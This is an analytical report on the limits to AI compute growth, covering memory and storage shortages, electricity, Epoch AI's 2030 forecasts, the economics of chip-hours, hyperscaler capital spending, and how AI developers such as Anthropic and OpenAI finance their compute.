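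These are shares of what the designers pay for parts. Customers also pay NVIDIA's large profit margin, so memory makes up much less than 63% of a chip's selling price.

Epoch attributes the rise to chips having more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200. The steep price increases came later and affected ordinary DRAM first.

### How HBM makes ordinary memory scarce

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same companies and compete for the same wafers. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026), which draws on an interview with Micron, reports that making one bit of HBM uses the capacity to make roughly three bits of ordinary memory. TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* gives the same ratio, so the figure does not depend only on Micron, which sells memory.

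If a factory that can make 100 TB of ordinary DRAM a day moves 30% of its wafers to HBM, it will make 70 TB of ordinary DRAM and 10 TB of HBM a day, and its total output will fall by a fifth. Each gigabyte of HBM displaces three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, so the 288 GB in one B300 displaces 864 GB, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each.

By 2026 this had given the memory makers a reason to move some wafers back from HBM to ordinary DRAM. HBM cost about $16,400 per terabyte and ordinary DRAM $15,200 to $24,000, so a wafer of HBM brought in at most a little over a third as much as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Long contracts and the importance of customers such as NVIDIA keep the makers producing HBM, but they can ask for much higher prices when those contracts are renewed. TrendForce's forecast that HBM will cost $24,000 to $44,000 per terabyte in 2027 is consistent with this. Even at the top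 of that range, a wafer of HBM would earn slightly less than a wafer of ordinary DRAM at the lowest 2026 price.

### How far prices have risen

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). Most of the rise came early. Samsung said its prices rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise another 58 to 63% in the second, as Fortune (2026) reported in May.

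Prices have since risen more slowly. TrendForce forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices will rise 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026. For 2027 it expects rises of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these 2027 increases would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of the year than at the start.

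Buyers don't all pay these prices. Long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half the memory now being bought, according to TrendForce findings reported in MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. Smaller companies are worse off. Gerry Chen, the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules, said in November that the company couldn't get enough memory through its contracts and was buying the rest on the spot market at 30 to 50% above the contract price.

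Large buyers are economising too. Swain (2026) reports in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* that cloud companies and server makers have replaced some 96 GB and 128 GB memory modules with 32 GB and 64 GB ones since the first half of 2026.

Forecasts differ on whether memory will leave less money for the rest of AI infrastructure in 2027 than in 2026. On TrendForce's figures, higher memory prices would leave the big cloud companies with slightly less to spend on everything else. Kim's *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns* reports that the Korean broker KB Securities expects memory's share of AI infrastructure investment to rise from 14% in 2025 to 40% in 2026 and 57% in 2027, with total investment growing by 60% in 2027. On KB's figures, memory would slow the growth of other spending but not stop it. If the 2026 total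 is 100, the amount left for processors, buildings and power would rise from 60 in 2026 to 69 in 2027, an increase of about 15%.

### When the memory shortage could end

*AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that a new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to become operational. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, estimates that building and equipping one takes two years or more. Micron says that output becomes meaningful only a few quarters after production starts. A company that decided to build when prices began to rise sharply in late 2025 would therefore have little extra memory to sell before 2028. Some plants were already under way, including Micron's in Idaho, where it expects to start production in 2027.

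Swain reports Micron's outlook. Herbst reports the outlooks of Team Group, SK Hynix and Willy Shih, who teaches supply-chain strategy at Harvard Business School. Báo Mới's *Khan hiếm chip nhớ nghiêm trọng tại Mỹ* gives the forecasts by Goldman Sachs and CSIS. 聯合新聞網's *DRAM漲價潮恐反轉* gives TrendForce's forecast of 27 November.

| Forecaster | Sells memory? | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | no | ordinary DRAM prices fall from early 2028, or late 2027 if demand weakens sooner |
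| Willy Shih | no | new factories reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | no | shortage lasts until 2028 |
| Team Group | yes | balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Micron | yes | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026, no date for balance |
| SK Hynix | yes | shortage lasts until 2030 |
| CSIS | no | shortage could last until 2030 |

The sellers mostly give later dates for the end of the shortage, and they benefit if customers believe them, because a customer who expects a shortage until 2030 will accept worse terms than one who expects a glut in 2028. Micron has committed more than 75% of its 2027 output and is negotiating over 2028, largely through take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for the agreed quantity even if it no longer wants it. But these contracts are also evidence for the sellers' view, since companies with good reason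 to doubt it have committed to buying memory years ahead.

The forecasts disagree partly because they cover different products. Digitec's *Trendforce*, an article in a Swiss retailer's magazine, notes that TrendForce forecasts contract prices for ordinary DRAM, while the makers are talking about all memory, including HBM. HBM could stay scarce after ordinary DRAM gets cheaper. Digitec still finds it hard to reconcile falling prices in early 2028 with Micron's prediction of a much tighter year, and many investors seem to as well. Kim reports that shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen 38% from their peaks in three months, to about three times the next year's expected earnings. KB Securities calls this a bargain, but the simpler reading is that investors expect those earnings to collapse.

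Supply forecasts have also changed quickly. *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia) cites a Nikkei report that memory makers would need to raise output by about 12% a year for two years to close the gap, when Counterpoint Research expected only 7.5%. By September, Counterpoint expected DRAM capacity to grow by 50% over 2026 to 2028, which is more than 14% a year even if spread over three years. It also expected the new plants more than six months earlier than before. Demand may have risen too, so faster supply growth doesn't guarantee that the shortage will end sooner.

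Memory makers could probably have expanded sooner. IDC (2026), another market research firm, says that AI demand is the main cause of the shortage, but that the largest producers have made it worse by putting profitability ahead of volume. They have reason to be careful about expanding. Shih warns that memory booms have always ended once new factories opened, and Howell (2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity after this one in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, written for CSIS.

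Double ordering could make a memory glut worse. A customer that fears a shortage orders the same memory from two suppliers and cancels one order when the other arrives. Counterpoint sees a risk of this in servers. If it is happening, some of today's orders will be cancelled, and memory makers are building factories to fill them.

### Flash and hard disks

Persistent storage also became expensive in 2026. Micron's flash prices rose about 30% in a single quarter, faster than its DRAM prices. But the flash shortage seems to be ending first. 聯合新聞網's *NAND Flash明年供需反轉* reports that by 19 November TrendForce expected the flash market to be oversupplied in 2027, with contract prices flat or down by up to 5% in the first quarter and falling for every product type from the second.

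Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026) reports that American cloud companies are ordering more flash drives for 2027, but Chinese ones have cut their orders by more than the American increase. TrendForce attributes the cuts to the Chinese companies' difficulty getting enough AI chips, their large existing stocks of drives, and a price war over tokens. The shortage of processors has left these companies with less use for storage. TrendForce also expects the supply of flash to grow by 25 to 30% in 2027.

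In July, TrendForce still expected DRAM supply to overtake demand only in the second half of 2027 (Niederste-Berg, 2026, *TrendForce*). That forecast moved by about half a year in four months, which is a reason to treat all DRAM forecasts as provisional.

Hard disks are harder to buy. *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год* (2026) reports that Seagate said in October that customers had already reserved most of its 2028 production of high-capacity data-centre disks, and that some agreements run to 2030. Seagate has agreed prices for 2027 but not yet for all of 2028. TechRadar's *Hard drives were supposed to lose the storage war* reports that Western Digital has also committed some of its capacity for 2028 and 2029.

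AI training, though, needs only a small part of the disk capacity being shipped. Seagate shipped 695 exabytes of data-centre disks in its 2026 financial year, up 40% from the year before, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC, STX Stocks Slide Up To 10%*. An exabyte is a million terabytes. The whole storage system Meta used to train Llama 3 held 0.24 exabytes, or about three hours of Seagate's shipments. The 325,000 TB of video that would yield as many tokens as Llama 3's text would fill the disks Seagate ships in about four hours.

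Expanding disk supply also costs much less than expanding memory supply. Toshiba plans to nearly double its capacity for AI and cloud disks by the 2027 financial year for about $380 million, around a fortieth of the cost of the cheapest new memory factory. Toshiba is the smallest of the three makers, but the others can add capacity without building much. Seagate prefers to fit more data on each disk. Its current generation holds 4 TB per platter, and Seagate plans to send customers samples with 5 TB per platter by the end of 2027. It has reached 8 TB per platter in the laboratory.

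No AI developer appears to have publicly blamed a delayed model on a lack of disks or flash, but Transformer reported that a chip shortage was one reason growth in pretraining paused. A developer short of disk space can delete old checkpoints or video it has already converted into tokens, and pay a premium for any space it still needs. Disk costs $40 per terabyte, so even doubling the price would add little to the cost of a training run. The disk shortage mostly affects companies that store large archives.

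### Electricity as a rival limit

In late 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in a podcast interview that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't install because it lacked finished buildings with power. He said the supply of chips was no longer his problem. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers generate electricity on site, as xAI has done with gas turbines in Memphis.

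Getting electricity quickly is harder than paying for it. In Lockwood's example of storage power, a Blackwell chip needs about 1.9 kilowatts, so one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, supports about 520,000 chips. If chips cost $40,000 each and last five years, they cost $4.2 billion a year. A gigawatt of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $0.7 billion a year. Doubling the price of power would add only about 14% to the combined bill, so developers can afford expensive generators that get a site running sooner.

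The same gigawatt of chips, with 288 GB of HBM each, needs about 150,000 TB in total. Making that much HBM uses factory capacity that could have produced the memory for 28 million laptops.

Prices suggest that memory was the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in 2026. If most buyers had been waiting for electricity, they would have had little reason to pay five times as much for memory they couldn't use. Stockpiling weakens this argument, and CIGI reports hoarding at levels from street traders to major manufacturers. The tighter limit also varies by company. Microsoft could be waiting for buildings while a smaller rival with an empty, powered hall waits for servers.

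Electricity supply may also affect when memory gets cheaper. TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will fall in 2028, partly because of new factories and partly because server shipments will grow more slowly. Possible causes of that slowdown include power limits, stricter data-centre policy after the American midterm elections, tighter export controls, and less lending by NVIDIA to smaller cloud companies. Developers will get more hardware if prices fall because factories have expanded, but if prices fall because developers lack the power to run more hardware, electricity will have replaced memory as the constraint.

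### Epoch's 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* compared four limits on the largest training run that a developer could carry out by 2030.

| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, several linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
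| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, and more chips can't remove that limit. Training consists of many updates in sequence, and each requires data to pass forward and back through every layer of the model. Developers can process more text per update, but beyond some point this improves the model very little.

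Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3 405B, would probably be feasible, with electricity as the tightest limit and chips next. It identified packaging and HBM as the main constraints on chip production and expected manufacturers' planned expansions to ease both by 2030. The packaging shortage has begun to ease, but the HBM shortage has not. Epoch considered memory only as a part of the chip, so it did not predict that ordinary DRAM would become five times as expensive.

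Despite the shortage in 2026, the study's ranking for 2030 may still be right for a single training run. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 16 million H100s for six months, slightly more than the 15 million that Epoch counted worldwide around the start of 2026. About 1.8 million Rubin chips could do the same work. One very rich company could plausibly buy the roughly 530,000 TB of HBM in those chips, which would be worth $8.7 billion at 2026 prices, or a quarter of the whole HBM market in 2025.

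Electricity looks harder to secure. Assuming 3 kilowatts for each Rubin chip, including its share of the server and cooling, the training run needs about 5.5 GW, close to the 6 GW in Epoch's study. Epoch expected single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030. In 2025, Meta announced plans to expand its Hyperion site in Louisiana to as much as 5 GW over several years, the top of that range. Even with a site that size, the run would need a second site or more efficient chips. Inference is easier to place because operators can put copies of a model wherever there is spare power, but it depends more on memory. Electricity could therefore limit the biggest training runs while memory limits how many people and agents can use the resulting models.

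No evidence from 2026 shows latency constraining AI developers. This is unsurprising because the latency limit is at least 80,000 times Llama 3's training compute. The data limit is as uncertain as it was in 2024.

The study's forecast for chips looks achievable if production keeps growing. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year from 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, it will reach about 590 million by the start of 2030. One developer would need only a sixth of them to have the 100 million that Epoch considered most likely. But 590 million H100-equivalents is about 67 million Rubin chips, which would draw 200 GW at 3 kilowatts each, around 40% of average US electricity use. Later chips will do more work per watt, but even if they do four times as much, the total would be 50 GW, and most of the power plants and grid connections would have to be ready within about three years.

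## What drives investment in AI hardware, and could the money run out first?

Companies pay for chips, buildings and power connections years before earning any money from them. Whether they keep paying depends first on how much the resulting work is worth.

### When a chip-hour is worth buying

An extra hour on an AI chip is worth buying as long as the work it yields sells for more than the hour costs. Let $c$ be the cost of a chip-hour, $w$ the hourly cost of a person who could do the work instead, and $y$ the hours of that person's work that one chip-hour yields. The chip-hour pays for itself if

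$$w \times y > c$$

Large customers rarely disclose what they pay per chip-hour, but OpenAI's average for 2025 can be estimated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew over the year from about 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100 chip). This implies a price of $1.70 to $2 per H100-equivalent hour, depending on how steadily capacity grew. H100 rents then rose about 30% between November 2025 and spring 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, so $2.50 is a reasonable round figure for 2026.

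If a programmer costs an employer $60 an hour, a chip-hour at $2.50 breaks even when it saves two and a half minutes of the programmer's work. Time spent instructing the AI and checking its output must be subtracted from the saving. If a chip-hour produces code that would have taken ten minutes to write, but someone needs eight minutes to check it, the net saving is two minutes and the employer loses money.

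The rule also shows why hardware that could match a worker would draw heavy investment. On Carlsmith's estimate, a single H100 probably has enough processing power to match a brain. If software turned one H100 into a competent programmer, each chip-hour would cost $2.50 and produce $60 worth of work. Running day and night, the chip would earn over $500,000 a year, so a buyer would recover its $40,000 price in about a month. If it also needed 59 TB of high-bandwidth memory, the estimate based on the brain's synapses, the memory would add about $22 an hour when spread over five years, and the machine would still be very profitable.

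Companies would then borrow to buy every chip they could. At $40,000 each, $1 trillion would buy 25 million chips, which could do the work of about 110 million people working 2,000 hours a year. The world has only about 30 million software engineers, so the price of programming would soon fall, and buyers would use the chips for other kinds of work. Investment would slow only when cheaper work or more expensive chips had closed the gap between what a chip earns and what it costs.

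AI doesn't have to replace a whole worker to attract investment. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that some Apple engineers are allowed to use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. At $60 an hour, an engineer who used the full allowance would have to get five extra hours of work done to justify it. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to roughly a million output tokens per person per day. At the token prices used in the Apple estimate, that is about $60 a day, so the tokens would need to save each employee about an hour of work a day. These figures show what employers are willing to spend, which may be more than they gain.

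### Sales lost for lack of chips

A developer whose servers are full loses sales until it gets more chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic then agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the whole price were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, almost three times OpenAI's 2025 average. The true rate is lower because the deal also includes chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

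*Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. That spending was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026).

Developers usually have to book capacity before they know how many customers will want it. Anthropic would gain from booking an extra chip-hour if the chance of selling it was above 55%, assuming it would earn as much as the company's average chip-hour. A year earlier, even a guaranteed sale would not have covered the cost. The threshold for serving customers is probably lower, because some of Anthropic's compute went to training and research. OpenAI, for example, split its compute about equally between serving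 customers and research in 2025.

### Rivalry between developers

Developers may also spend more than is profitable for the industry as a whole. Suppose two companies share a market worth $60 billion, and each can spend $10 billion or $20 billion on hardware. If both spend $10 billion, they split the market and each keeps $20 billion after paying for hardware. If only one spends $20 billion, its better model brings in $45 billion in sales, leaving it with $25 billion and its rival with $5 billion. If both spend $20 billion, they split the market evenly again and each keeps only $10 billion. Each company therefore earns more by spending $20 billion, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if they each spent $10 billion.

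In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic will slow down only if its competitors do too. In the prospectus, Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

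### State support

Governments subsidise both the production and the purchase of AI hardware. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, about as much as the four largest cloud companies plan to spend every three weeks in 2026. The grants increase the future supply of chips but give developers no money to buy them. A 2025 tax law helps buyers by letting American companies deduct the full price of new servers in the first year. This is worth about $3 per $100 of servers to a profitable company that pays 21% tax, borrows at 8% and would otherwise spread the deduction evenly over five years.

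Politicians also have reason to keep the spending going. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. A sudden fall in AI investment would therefore hurt the whole economy. But government support so far is too small to replace current private investment.

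### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on capital investment (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The table also includes their plans for the year, taken from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capex.

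| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion for the quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Epoch predicted in June 2026 that the capex of the four companies in the table and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The four companies' capex did exceed their operating cash flow that quarter.

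Epoch AI expected AI capex, including that of other companies, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equivalent to almost 1% of world output or 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capex by the largest cloud companies alone will pass $1 trillion in 2027. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America estimates that these companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

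They are covering the gap by borrowing and selling shares. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet has planned a sale of securities worth $85 billion, and Meta one of up to $95 billion. Investors reacted badly to the third-quarter results, and the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value.

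### What developers earn

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so their revenue pays for much of the hardware that the cloud companies buy. Both usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that their combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, faster growth than in either of the two previous years.

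Anthropic's growth has since slowed. The October figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026), and the earlier ones from Epoch AI.

| End of | Anthropic's run rate | Average growth per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $9 billion | |
| March 2026 | $30 billion | 49% |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | 21% |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | 8% |

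Growth of 8% a month still compounds to about 2.4-fold a year. The run rate rose by $10 billion in October, so the slowdown may be temporary.

OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published its accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. In October 2026, OpenAI told investors that its run rate had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Some press reports in September had already put the run rate near $70 billion.

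Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are also not directly comparable. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI would report $80.

Anthropic's losses look much worse than they are. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Its operating loss for the same period was $693 million. Anthropic made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter, then had an operating loss of $567 million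 in the third.

Across the industry, revenue is still far below spending. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. If AI capex stayed at $1 trillion a year and the hardware lasted five years, companies would eventually have to write off $1 trillion a year, five times that market. Some of the hardware pays for itself in other ways, for instance by choosing advertisements on Facebook. If the market tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion in about a year and a half, but at 30% growth a year it would take more than six years.

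### Borrowing against future revenue

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, most of which Anthropic did not borrow.

About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can take the proceeds from selling the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest part of this guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while another $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. The first rate is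 lower partly because of the guarantee and partly because those lenders are repaid first.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google partly protects the lenders if Fluidstack stops paying.

Higher interest rates alone would raise the cost of AI hardware only a little, and a chip's useful life matters more. Paying for a $40,000 chip in equal instalments over five years costs about $1.08 an hour at 5.75% interest, $1.16 at 8.5% and $1.36 at 15%. If a better chip made it worthless after three years, the cost at 5.75% would rise to about $1.70 an hour. Lenders therefore have more reason to worry about whether Anthropic will still want the chips in year five than about an extra percentage point of interest.

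Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. Its evidence is strong for Anthropic, because lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and some did so without a guarantee. The evidence is weaker for companies that no large supplier will vouch for. The article dates from August, before technology shares fell in the autumn.

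Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November was another test of investors' willingness to fund AI. The company sold shares worth $81.3 billion, the largest amount ever raised in an initial public offering, and another $26 billion privately. Buyers in the private sale included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Microsoft. Potential investors had been lowering their estimates of Anthropic's value for weeks, but the company still priced its shares above the expected range.

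Anthropic will need much more money if it uses all the computing capacity it has booked. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade. That averages about $81 billion a year, which equals Anthropic's revenue run rate in October. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would have to earn about $147 billion a year. Some of the agreements are conditional, so the final bill may be lower. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs doesn't expect Anthropic to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030.

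### How far spending has passed earlier assumptions

In Sandberg's 2014 model, a brain emulation project has a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion. The four largest cloud companies now spend $1 billion on capital expenditure every 11 hours. Under the price trends in his earlier roadmap with Bostrom, a project with $34.5 billion, the amount behind Anthropic's Google chips, could afford a given amount of processing six to ten years before a project with $1 billion. Forecasters who expected modest budgets would therefore have predicted too late a date for reaching that amount, even if they were right about prices.

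OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found in 2018 that the processing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. At the time, the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars. If the trend had continued while chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the hardware for one such run would have cost more than $10 trillion by 2025. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University argued that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties would make such growth unsustainable.

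They were right about the growth rate. Over the longer period since 2010, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. The chips Meta used to train Llama 3 405B cost about $490 million, which is still within Sandberg's range. But total spending on AI hardware has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, because companies also buy chips for research and for serving customers.

### How much of the world's compute is left to take

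By taking capacity from other users, leading developers can for a while increase their compute faster than chip production grows. Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025, inferring much of it from electricity use, spending and the capacity of known data centres.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
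| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, and Epoch thinks roughly 16 million of those were in operation, so the five developers had 38% of the operating total. That assumes chips take three months to install. If they take six, only 12 million were running and the share was about half. Epoch concludes that the share was probably under half. The rest went to uses such as recommending content on social media, smaller AI developers and scientific models.

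OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. If all five developers started with a combined 38% and grew at the same pace, they would be using all of the world's compute by 2029. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year while theirs still quadrupled, they would reach that point around the beginning of 2028.

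In practice, growth would slow earlier, because the developers would have to outbid increasingly profitable users for the remaining chips. Once they held most of the capacity, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch calculates that quadrupling compute every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Doubling alone would raise spending from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

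### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI also compared demand for tokens with the capacity to serve them. It modelled NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and adjusted the results using 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their total output depends heavily on input length.

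| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all these chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch estimates from several rough indicators that demand is 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. It expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year. At the lowest estimate of demand, the chips would fall short after about ten months, in late 2026, with the longest inputs, and after more than four years with the shortest.

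The tenfold figure is uncertain. It relies partly on Google's token counts, and ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Google's models processed only four times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. The two counts may cover different products. Many tokens also come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6, and better small models can take over work that used to need large ones. If demand outgrows capacity, Epoch expects the price of tokens from large models to rise and everyday users to switch to cheaper models.

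### If spending stopped growing

AI compute would keep growing for years after investment levelled off, because companies would still be adding new chips to the old ones. The table assumes that the world's compute has just tripled in a year, that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year and that nobody retires old chips.

| Capex in the following years | Growth, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total after three years |
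|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 70% a year | 2.5× | 2.3× | 2.3× | 13× |
| Stays flat | 1.9× | 1.6× | 1.5× | 4.5× |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 2.7× |

If compute had continued to triple each year, it would have grown 27-fold in three years, to six times the level reached with flat spending. If training keeps the same share of all compute, the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that this shortfall would reduce capability gains by a little less than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

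The full effect could be larger, because researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model this and derive that the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute went from quadrupling each year to doubling, task length would take twice as long to double. They assume that AI cannot speed up its own research without more compute, so they may overestimate the delay.

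### Would money or supply run out first?

Money could run out first because the cloud companies depend on outside investors. Their profits no longer cover their capital spending, so they can keep raising it at the current rate only if lenders and shareholders supply ever larger sums. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a global selloff in October as investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off quickly, while borrowing costs rose. Alphabet's management has admitted that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

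Companies that buy AI may not be gaining enough from it. Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, which suggests many find its AI useful. But a company can raise its AI budget long before it knows whether the tools have increased its profits, and can cut that budget just as quickly.

The guarantees also concentrate the risk. If Anthropic's revenue collapsed, Google could lose a large customer and much of the value of its roughly 13% stake, and have to pay the money it has promised to data-centre lenders. Broadcom could have to cover defaulted debt just as orders for its chips fell. Suppliers that now make borrowing easier might then stop doing so at once.

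An article in The Information, a technology news site, calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that implies total investment of nearly $7 trillion by 2030. The article introduces a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. These companies are more likely to be short of capital than Microsoft or Google, so their experience may not apply to the whole industry.

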